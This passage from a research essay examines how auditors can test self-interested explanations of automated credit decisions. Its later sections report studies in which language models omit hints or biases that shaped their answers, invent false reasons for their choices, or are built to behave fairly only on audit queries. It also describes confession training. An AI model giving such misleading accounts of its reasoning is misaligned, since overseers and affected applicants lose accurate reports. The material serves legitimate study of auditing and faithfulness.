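If an influence of 0.1 were typical of 10,000 refusals, a random change of address would reverse about 1,000 of them. A squared penalty is therefore weakest against a fault that affects many people a little. The bank may also gain less by hiding a small influence, but the penalty shrinks faster than the gain unless the gain also falls with the square of the influence. A small influence is also easy to miss, since three tests on one file will show no effect of such an address 73% of the time. An auditor who suspects this kind of fault should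 test addresses on many files and base the penalty on the total.

She also faces a trade-off that the threshold $\alpha^*$ doesn't show. Testing fewer inputs more thoroughly reduces the chance errors that an honest bank pays for, but it also lowers $\sigma$, which makes it cheaper to hide an input on purpose.

A bank doesn't have to choose between the truth and zero. Suppose it gains in proportion to how far it understates the influence of the address, at a rate of $g$ euros per unit. Its best understatement is

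$$\Delta - p = \frac{g}{2w\sigma}$$

With $g$ at 2 million, $w$ at 16 million and $\sigma$ at 0.5, the understatement is 0.125, so the bank reports 0.375 when the truth is 0.5. Any positive $g$ produces some understatement, however large the penalty. But an auditor who knows $g$ can add the 0.125 back. Unlike in the cheap-talk model, the bank has no reason to respond by reporting a lower number, because any further understatement would cost more in penalties than it gained. Only influences below 0.125 stay hidden, since the bank reports all of them as zero.

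### Who pays the auditor

These rules assume that the auditor wants to find the truth. If the company under audit pays her and she hopes for more work, she may prefer not to find too much. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports good experimental evidence on this from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, collected with the state's environmental regulator.

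Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. An auditor who filed false reports could lose his licence, but few people took the reports seriously. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements alone would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking them all.

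The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

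At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) as above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in independent measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the independent ones. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

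Under the new system, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

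Some false reporting persisted under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent measurements at the same plants. The trial also can't show which part of the reform caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe the auditor assigned to it, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

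The reform resembles the rule that Zhang and colleagues recommend because the researchers randomly chose which readings to repeat, regardless of what the auditor had written. It would carry over best to algorithm audits that consist of measurements. For example, a second team can resubmit the same applications with different addresses and count how often the bank's decision changes. If the audit instead depends on judging whether the bank's explanation was reasonable, a second team can't expect to reach the same answer as the first auditor.

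### Immunity for candid reports

A regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing what a bank pays for admitting a fault. Mr Smith's bank could save 2 million euros by concealing its fault and faced a 10 million fine if caught, so it broke even at a 20% chance of discovery. That assumed the regulator doesn't fine a bank for a fault it admits. If she fines it 5 million for the postal rule even when it comes forward, admitting the fault costs 7 million, and the bank will conceal it unless it thinks discovery is at least 70% likely. Waiving the fine for banks that come forward brings the threshold back to 20% without extra inspections.

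American aviation has worked on this principle since the 1970s. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of hazards and near misses from pilots and others. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says the programme failed because the people it needed didn't trust the FAA, which also punishes violations. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore brought in NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, as an "honest broker". From 1976, NASA received the reports and removed the names, and the FAA promised not to discipline people over most of the incidents they reported.

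Under the current terms, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone, a rule that NASA (2021) quotes from the federal regulations. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA tells people not to report them through the system because it has to forward such reports with the names attached.

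If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will impose no fine and suspend no licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was not deliberate.
2. It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

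A report therefore works like insurance. It ordinarily can't get the pilot into trouble, and it protects him if the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else. The deadline forces him to decide whether to file before he knows how likely the FAA is to find out. This works only because the FAA keeps looking for violations, since a pilot who was certain nobody would find out would have no use for a waiver.

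Early immunity was broader, since a single timely report could protect everyone involved in an incident, including those who hadn't reported it. In 1979, the head of the FAA proposed to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency felt unable to enforce its rules properly. Pilots' and operators' associations protested, and he settled for a compromise. That year, the system's advisory committee, which included both sides, evaluated the system and concluded that it had increased the flow of safety information. Eisenbraun mentions a warning that led an airport to resurface a dangerously slippery runway. But most of the FAA's own replies to the committee reported little benefit. The evidence is much weaker than in Gujarat, because there was no comparison group and the 1976 change introduced both new terms and a new recipient for the reports.

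The idea is harder to apply to banks than to pilots. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign owes nobody compensation, and he may be on the next plane that encounters it. If the regulator waived only the fine, an honest explanation would still cost Mr Smith's bank 2 million euros in compensation. To remove that cost, she would have to let the bank keep the money at the expense of Mr Smith and the other applicants it turned down.

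An anonymous report about a credit model could warn every other bank that rents the same model, but it wouldn't help Mr Smith, because nobody could tell which bank had sent it. NASA gets candid reports partly because it doesn't audit the people who write them. A bank regulator who wanted similar reports would have to let someone else collect them and give up using them as evidence in her own audit.

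A regulator who wants to keep the names could still offer a waiver with a deadline. She would have to decide when a bank "should have known" about a fault in its model. For Mr Smith's bank, that would be the date of the engineers' bug report. Under a ten-day rule, the bank would have had to come forward soon afterwards, when no auditor was asking and the chance of discovery still looked small.

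## The case for using interested explanations as evidence

Most auditors can't offer waivers or dictate what goes into the bank's letters. The letter about Mr Smith's income comes from people who would rather not pay compensation. An auditor can still treat it as a claim to test, much as a tax inspector treats a return. Whether testing it is worthwhile depends on how much work a true explanation would save and how much work it takes to catch a false one.

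### What a truthful explanation saves

In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues count how many applications an auditor must submit to learn whether a bank's model is *sensitive* to an input, meaning that changing only that input changes the decision for at least some applicants. The bank answers each application with a decision and an explanation, which it produces by a method both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor also knows what type of model the bank uses.

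Without explanations, the auditor would submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the address. If the address changes the decision in 1% of such pairs, she needs about 300 pairs, or 600 applications, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision.

If the model is linear, a truthful counterfactual cuts this to a single application. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff, as the points rule does. The shortest way from refusal to approval runs straight across the boundary between them, so the nearest counterfactual $x'$ satisfies

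$$x' - x = -\frac{w^{\top}x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Every input changes in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual leaves Mr Smith's address alone, the address has a weight of zero, and the model ignores it for everybody.

Under the points rule, his total is his income in thousands of euros, minus 15 for living in the penalised district, minus 30. If an address could be partly in a district, his nearest counterfactual would add 44 euros to his income and move him two thirds of the way out of the district. A bank that had promised to report the nearest change couldn't truthfully send the letter about 10,000 euros.

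But an address is either inside a district or outside it, so whether the nearest change is a new address or a higher income depends on the units used for income. If the bank counts income in thousands of euros, the new address is nearer (a distance of 1 against 10). If it counts in hundreds of thousands, the higher income is nearer (0.1 against 1), and a truthful letter can omit the address. The single-application result therefore holds only for inputs that vary continuously, so it does not cover many of the inputs that worry auditors of banks.

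Yadav and colleagues also study *anchors*, which are rules that fix the decision for every applicant who meets certain conditions. "We refuse everyone in your district who earns less than 45,000 euros" is an anchor for Mr Smith. With it, the auditor knows the decisions on many invented applicants and no longer has to submit them. But a truthful anchor can also be useless. "We refuse everyone in your district who earns 35,000 euros or less" gives her no information beyond the refusal itself if she already knows that a higher income never hurts an applicant. In the worst case, anchors like this save her almost no queries.

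Anchors did better in the experiments. On census data, an auditor who used them reconstructed a linear model more accurately with less than half as many queries. But the researchers drew those anchors as boxes of a fixed size around each application, and a bank that wanted to slow the audit could truthfully supply useless ones instead.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path, the list of tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the suspicious input on the path and, if it isn't there, changes one of the tested values to reach another branch. The table gives average results for the largest trees that Yadav and colleagues tried.

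| Dataset | Input under suspicion | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

An input can appear on a path without affecting any decision if both branches below it end in the same result, so the auditor would still want to confirm the finding with a pair of applications. Because a computer can run 905 queries in very little time, needing fewer queries matters mainly when the bank limits how many she may submit.

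### What it costs to catch a false one

All these results assume a truthful provider. *XAudit* suggests that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries, so that a bank can't answer with a different model. It then considers a bank that gives true decisions but false explanations. A bank might do this if the auditor already had some of its past decisions and could catch it lying about them.

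She can test an anchor by submitting $n$ applications from its region and comparing the share with the stated decision, $\hat{\tau}$, with the true share $\tau$. The chance that her estimate is off by $\Delta$ or more is at most

$$\Pr\left(|\tau - \hat{\tau}| \ge \Delta\right) \le 2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}$$

The auditor needs 738 applications to get an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to get one within one point. Random testing for a sensitive address needs 118 applications if 5% of pairs reveal it and 598 if 1% do. The comparison is rough, because an exception to an anchor isn't the same as a pair that reveals the address. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor does better to ignore anchors and test at random when the provider is likely to lie.

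It also underrates anchors that allow no exceptions. If the bank claims to refuse everyone in a region, one approval refutes it. If 5% of the region are exceptions, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding one with 59 applications. A claim that the bank refuses "about 90%" of the region takes far more applications to check, so she should insist on rules without exceptions where the model permits them.

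A counterfactual explanation makes two claims: that an altered applicant would get a different decision, and that no applicant closer to the original would. An auditor can check the first with one query, but proving the second can be computationally hard for some types of model. *XAudit* proposes sampling the space between the two applicants and, whenever a closer applicant also gets a different decision, restarting the search from there. This can expose a false claim, but failing to find a closer applicant doesn't prove the claim true.

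The auditor can therefore skip the random tests only if the bank's counterfactual changes the address. She can then use it to build two applications that differ only in the address, and submit both to get her proof. If the counterfactual leaves the address unchanged, she still has to run the random tests, because she would expect a bank with something to hide to deny using the address.

### Holding the bank to its reasons

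A reason that nobody can check today may still be useful later, because it implies how the provider will treat other people in the same position. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer. If he tells one guest she can't come in because of her white shoes, then lets in another guest wearing white shoes, the shoes weren't the reason he turned the first guest away.

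A reason must imply the decision, so that anyone who fits the description gets the same result. A single applicant can't test this, because she can check only that the reason is true of her and fits her own result. The bank can pass both checks by inventing a new harmless model for each applicant and explaining that model instead. Such models are easy to find, since if a harmless model disagrees with the decision, reversing its outputs produces one that agrees.

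The invented models can't all be the bank's real model, though. If the real one uses a forbidden input, there must be two possible applicants who match on every permitted input and get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an *incoherent pair*. To see how rare such pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four of the 24 inputs as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and personal status. They then replaced applicants' forbidden inputs with those of other real applicants. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, but in only 0.27% when they replaced sex and personal status alone.

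At those rates, an observer would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second to be 99% sure of finding a contradiction. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9%.) The pairs are also artificial, and people who pool their letters will seldom find two who match on 20 inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly found that such people will seldom have enough neighbours to test a local explanation.

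An auditor could compare matched pairs without reading any letters, so she doesn't need an explanation for that. An explanation helps when it covers more people than an exact match would. Suppose the bank writes, "We refused you because we don't lend to people who earn less than 45,000 euros." Under the points rule, the auditor needs to find only one borrower who earns between 30,000 and 45,000 euros to contradict that sentence, whatever else is in the borrower's file.

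The letter also limits the bank's defence, so it can be useful even if its explanation is false. A bank that has given no reason can wait for the auditor's findings and then look for an explanation that fits them. If it has blamed Mr Smith's income in writing, it has to explain why it lent to people who earn no more than he does, and offering a new reason means admitting that the letter was incomplete.

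For this to work, the bank must state its reason as a rule. "Your income was the main factor" implies nothing about other applicants, and the "principal reasons" that American lenders have to give commit them to little more. Somebody must keep the decisions and letters together and have the authority to compare them across applicants. The bank must not be able to dismiss a contradiction by saying that it has since updated the model. A dated cryptographic commitment would prevent this. Contradictions must also have consequences for the bank. A bank that foresees this will write vaguer letters, so the auditor can't let the bank choose the wording.

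### When the model explains itself

A bank could also replace the points rule with a language model that reads each application, decides, and writes the letter. Language models readily explain their own answers, so the model would be both the subject of the audit and the source of the explanation, though it would have no compensation to pay.

Training can favour explanations that leave out inconvenient facts, even if the model has no plan to mislead. Developers have people or other models score a model's outputs, then adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A scorer who sees an explanation but not what caused the decision will reward a plausible explanation as much as an accurate one, and may reward it more if the accurate one is embarrassing. Developers decide what to reward, so their interests can also shape the explanations.

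Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a four-step test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to measure how much such explanations help someone predict the model's behavior.

1. A model reads a short profile, such as a patient's, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers pick another real profile that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the question about the new profile, once without the explanation and once with it.
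4. The researchers compare both guesses with the first model's actual answer.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors and scores 33%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets, with five predictors. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and scored between 11% and 37%. The average score was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 43%.

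*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many tests of self-explanations ignore randomness, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues checked this for two models. For one, Qwen3-32B, randomness would have capped the score at 78%, but the actual score was 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. This is much like an incoherent pair, and anyone could have found the inconsistency by testing the stated principle with one more question.

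The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly worse with these. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 2 or 3 points for the other families. This is evidence that models' explanations of themselves contain some information that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations still provided around nine tenths of the benefit, so an auditor could get most of it without asking the model under audit.

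### What the explanations leave out

Explanations can have predictive value on average and still miss the kind of fault an auditor looks for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, using pairs of applications written to differ in one attribute. They searched for attributes that shifted the decisions but that the models' written reasoning cited in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision changed.

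On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. For one pair of applicants with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio in its reasoning as a decisive obstacle for one and an acceptable risk for the other. Five of the seven models favoured women for loans, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and did not cite sex as a reason in most of the cases where it changed the decision.

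These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. An attribute that changes one decision in 25 hardly affects how well an outsider can predict typical cases, so an explanation can omit it and still score well, even though a bank's regulator would care about it a great deal. Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models misrepresent their use of protected characteristics. On the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. They infer that models mostly have trouble describing complicated reasoning. But their test would probably miss a bias as small as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

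In other studies, researchers plant the cause of a model's answer, so they know what its explanation should contain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 models test questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the answer the hint pointed to. These models write private reasoning before the answer that users see. The private reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55% of the cases, and the rate ranged from 20% to 95% across models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its private reasoning and in none of its visible answers.

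The private reasoning is then like the bank engineers' bug report, and the visible answer is like the letter to Mr Smith. An auditor should ask for both. But a visible answer may omit a hint just because it is brief, so the omission alone doesn't show an intention to hide the hint.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into a model's private reasoning, for example that it should leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because it hated humans. When the model left him off, they asked it directly why. In another version, the inserted reason was respectable, namely that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The table shows how often each model's answer disclosed the inserted reason.

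| Model | Hatred of humans | Respectable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |

The models usually made up another reason, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Hao and colleagues found that internal activity associated with deception and flattery rose while the models produced these made-up reasons, which they take as a sign of a systematic pattern. Part of the gap between the columns has a more innocent explanation. A model that has lost track of the cause and guesses will sometimes be right when the cause is a respectable one, but hardly ever when the cause is hatred of humans.

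### Mistakes and strategies

A self-report is *inaccurate* if the model is wrong about what caused its answer, and *strategic* if what it reports depends on the consequences of reporting. To tell them apart, a researcher can keep the cause fixed and change the consequences or who will read the report. Mistakes should stay roughly the same, while strategic omissions should become more common as the consequences of honesty get worse for the model.

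Much of the evidence is consistent with mistakes. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint slightly biases many steps of the reasoning, so that no single step would mention it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models which change to the input would have changed their answer. The models usually named a change that worked but couldn't reliably name the smallest one. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because the saving in *XAudit* depends on being given the smallest change.

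Evidence of strategic behavior is weaker. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested adapted to the audit rule mainly when the researchers explicitly stated the rewards. Hao and colleagues varied how embarrassing the reason was, but did not vary what the model stood to lose by admitting it.

An intermediate possibility is that training gives a model a fixed habit of leaving out embarrassing reasons, whoever is asking. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unacknowledged biases on ordinary questions and compared the pattern to motivated reasoning in people. Such a model would not be acting strategically, but it would leave out the same kinds of reasons that a dishonest bank would.

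How much an auditor can rely on a model's past accuracy depends on whether its errors are random or strategic. If they are random, its record on test questions is a fair guide to the accuracy of its next explanation. The auditor can't assume this if the model is strategic, because it might be accurate on every question except the ones that could get it into trouble. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to misreport, and they say it is an open question how their results carry over to models that try to obscure their reasoning.

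### Training models to confess

Training can reward admissions as well as convenient omissions. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which four OpenAI researchers explain a method the company has worked on, called *confessions*. The model does a task and receives a reward for the result. It then writes a confession about how it behaved, which is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which callers can turn themselves in, and they hypothesise that it will teach models to be as honest as possible in their confessions.

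In terms of the bank's choice, the method tries to reduce the gain from concealment to zero. It goes further than the immunity American pilots get for filing a report, which only spares them a penalty, because it gives the model a bonus.

Somebody still has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the judge can't tell a complete confession from a partial one, training will reward whatever looks complete, and the model may learn to admit small faults and omit those the judge would miss. Planted faults help because the judge then knows what the confession should include, but success on planted faults may not carry over to other faults. A confession also can't include causes the model has no access to. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, may have had no way of knowing that religion affected its loan decisions.

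The arrangement also depends on what the developer does with the confessions. If the developer uses them to find bad behaviour and train it away, the model will lose reward in later rounds for the behaviour it admits, so confessing will carry a penalty. An outside auditor who used the confessions as evidence against the developer would give it a reason to train its next model to confess less.

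## How much can be hidden in an explanation, and whether checks reveal it

The advice to disregard the bank's explanations rests on the belief that the bank can hide almost anything in them. Using them as evidence makes sense only if an auditor can catch at least some of the false ones. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by acting as a dishonest bank. In some experiments they explained a different model from the one that made the decisions. In others they gave only true explanations but chose which ones to give, which takes less deceit and is harder to detect.

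### Explaining a fairer model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that word for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about an opaque model, and the company replies with a short list of if-then rules that supposedly summarises it. The researchers wrote a program that finds convenient lists by minimising

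$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + cK$$

Disagreement is the share of complainants for whom the list and the model give different answers, and *fidelity* is the share for whom they agree. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. $K$ is the number of rules, so the last term keeps the list short. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair.

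They tried 12 settings on each of two datasets and had the program produce 50 lists per setting. They then picked the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the model's unfairness.

| Data | Model's gap | Explanation's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Repeat offending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance. Sex ranked second for the census model but last for its explanation. On the other dataset, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for its explanation.

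A single complaint gives the company even more freedom, because the rules then have to match only one of the model's decisions. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods showed a gap between the sexes. A woman's neighbourhood was the tenth of the complainants most similar to her. With the heaviest weight on fairness, they found, for each woman, a list of rules that agreed with her rejection and showed no gap in her neighbourhood.

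### Whether low fidelity gives the bank away

An explanation that is wrong about one defendant in four may still be honest, because honest summaries of complicated models make mistakes too. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with four datasets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. It found simple linear explanations with less than half the model's unfairness that still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in the census data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in the data on repeat offending and 90% in data on credit card default. Explanations built without regard to fairness agreed with the models only slightly more often, so an auditor can't treat low fidelity as a sign of cheating. The credit card result is the least impressive because the models had gaps of at most 4 points there, so there was little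 unfairness to hide.

In the 2019 experiments, the lists fitted the complainants slightly better than they fitted other people, so an auditor might expose a tailored explanation by trying it on a second group. When Aïvodji and colleagues tested this in 2021, the drop in fidelity was usually too small to be convincing evidence of tailoring. They also tested whether an explanation would stop fitting after the company updated its model. One explanation that hid a neural network's unfairness on the census data had a fidelity of 95% to that network and 93% to 95% to three other kinds of model. All four models had learned from the same data and probably agreed about most people anyway, which makes this result less surprising.

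Fidelity is a weak test because an explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still show no gap where the model has one. Suppose a model approves 370 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, a gap of 13 points. An explanation that approves 65 more women and 65 fewer men has no gap, yet it can match the model's decisions for 93.5% of people. Its fidelity is the same for women and men, so an auditor who compared fidelity by sex would not find the problem either.

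If she compared approval rates, she would find that the explanation approves 43.5% of women, but the model approved 37%. That comparison requires the decisions and each person's sex, and with those she can calculate the 13-point gap without reading the explanation, much as Bordt and colleagues recommend. Fairwashing of this kind works best on people who have the explanation but not the decisions, such as Mr Smith or a journalist.

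Aïvodji and colleagues offer the auditor a way to measure how much of the gap the bank could hide. Among all the explanations above a chosen fidelity, she looks for the one with the smallest gap. If even that one shows nearly the whole gap, the bank can't hide much. The range of gaps was wider on the census data than on the data about repeat offending, so fairwashing was easier on the census data. But a wide range is no evidence that the bank actually hid any of the gap.

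### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

In fairwashing, the deceit is in the bank's report. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a company can instead put the deceit in the model, which can mislead even an auditor who runs the explanation method herself. LIME and SHAP both query a model about artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when judging real people but behaved harmlessly when judging artificial ones.

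The discriminatory models decided by race alone or, on the German Credit data, by gender alone, so an accurate explanation would always rank that input first. For the altered models, LIME ranked another input first for 91% to 100% of the people tested, depending on the dataset, and SHAP did so for 84% to 100%. In a version that used two harmless inputs instead of one, the figures for SHAP fell to 67% and 71%.

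The models built to fool LIME still made the original discriminatory decision about everyone in the test data. Those built to fool SHAP made the original decision for only 75% to 91% of people, so a bank that used such a model would have to change up to a quarter of its decisions. The models built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, which is a reason for an auditor not to announce which method she will use. The experiment doesn't show how well the deception would work for a bank whose model uses the address as one of 20 inputs, because the models tested used only one attribute.

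A model can discriminate in its decisions about real people but behave fairly on the artificial inputs LIME uses to explain it. A proof that LIME ran correctly wouldn't expose the discrimination, but records of the model's decisions about real people would.

### Choosing the criterion after seeing the results

A bank can hide an input by choosing which true explanation to give, without misdescribing or altering its model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* considers a provider that has several true counterfactuals for the same person. It defines an explanation as *cherry-picked* if another available one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. The auditor sees only the stated criterion, which the provider can choose after looking at the candidates.

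In the paper's example, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and earns 25,000 euros. The lender has five counterfactuals, and these two matter:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| Counterfactual A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | −1.044 |
| Counterfactual B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | −1.025 |

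If the best explanation is the one with the fewest changes, A ranks first, and the lender has to tell her that a man with a slightly higher income would have got the loan. The lender would rather send B, so it looks for a criterion that ranks B first.

Distance is a respectable choice. To add up euros, years and categories, the lender divides each numerical difference by the range of that input among the applicant and the five candidates, which is 10,000 euros for income and five years for age. A change of gender or type of job counts as 1. The distances are then

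$$A:\ \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044 \qquad B:\ \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

The score is the distance with a minus sign, so B now ranks first. Nothing in the letter is false, and the criterion is standard. The paper calls this *omittance*, because the lender omits the criterion it really used.

The lender can also choose how to scale income within the new criterion. If it divided differences in income by 20,000 euros instead of 10,000 and changed nothing else, the distances would be 1.011 for A and 1.021 for B, and the counterfactual that changes her gender would come first again. The lender could avoid this result by using 10,000.

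### How much access it takes to catch a selective bank

An auditor with full access can rerun the stated procedure. In one test on the census data, the provider claimed to choose the nearest of ten candidate counterfactuals but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor caught this because some of the explanations weren't the nearest candidates. When the provider instead claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, ties were more common, so only eight of the first 100 explanations revealed the deception. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss it 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

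A larger sample also limits a provider that picks its criterion afterwards. The provider can easily find a respectable criterion that puts one convenient letter first, but finding one that does this for a thousand letters is much harder. If the provider still succeeds, the auditor could rerun everything without finding a discrepancy.

With partial access, the auditor might have the code but not the seeds the bank used. She could try to judge the explanations by quality, on the theory that avoiding certain inputs forces the bank to give worse explanations. The researchers tested this with 100 pairs of runs, each on the same 500 people. The two runs in a pair had the same seeds, but one could change any input and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. The search stops at the first counterfactual that works, so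 banning some inputs can lead it to a simpler one by chance.

An auditor who saw all 100 pairs would notice that the restricted runs were usually no better, but she sees only the one run that the bank reports. The scores also varied more between versions of the search method than between seeds, so a bank that is allowed to choose its method is even harder to catch.

The auditor could count how often the bank's letters suggest changing a sensitive input, such as sex, without judging the quality of the explanations. If an honest search would suggest such a change in 5% of letters, the chance that none of 100 letters would do so is about 0.6%. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence that the bank restricted its search, but it wouldn't show why. The bank could reply that it left these inputs out because applicants can't change their sex to get a loan.

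An auditor who sees only explanations can't even list the alternatives. The paper proves that if the bank might be using any model and any method, every explanation could be the best one available, so she can't show that it isn't. The exception is when the bank has said what type of model it uses. Suppose a lender approves people of one gender only if they earn more than 50,000 euros, and people of the other only if they earn no more than that. Some of its letters would advise people to earn more, and others to earn less. No points rule can produce both kinds of letter, because it gives income the same effect for everyone, so a lender that claimed to use one would have contradicted itself. Banks have long used simple scorecards of this type, though the paper notes that the law does not require them to.

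### Comparing letters

Applicants who compare their letters may catch a provider that invents a harmless model for each of them. Le Merrer and Trédan show that inventing one is easy when the provider's real model is a decision tree. The provider replaces each test of a forbidden input with the branch that the applicant would have taken.

The points rule can be written as a tree that first splits applicants by whether they live in a penalised district. Those who do need an income of 45,000 euros, and the rest need 30,000. If the bank leaves the district out of its letters, Mr Smith reads, "We refuse people who earn less than 45,000 euros." An applicant from a district without a penalty who earns 25,000 reads, "We refuse people who earn less than 30,000 euros." Each letter looks fine alone, but anyone who sees both knows that the bank has left something out.

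This comparison also works on letters that are entirely true. The bank told Mr Smith that he needed 10,000 euros more, and it would tell the other applicant that he needed 5,000 more. Those amounts imply the same two cutoffs, 45,000 and 30,000. With 20 inputs, cutoffs would differ for many legitimate reasons, but applicants could separate these reasons if the bank used a points rule. Each letter that states the exact shortfall $\Delta_i$ gives them an equation:

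$$\text{income}_i + \Delta_i = c + \sum_j r_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is applicant $i$'s value for another input $j$, $r_j$ is the extra income the bank requires per unit of that input, and $c$ is a constant. With 19 inputs besides income, there are 20 unknowns, so 20 sufficiently varied letters are enough to work them all out, including the 15,000 euros for the district. The letters don't have to mention the district, because the applicants know where they live.

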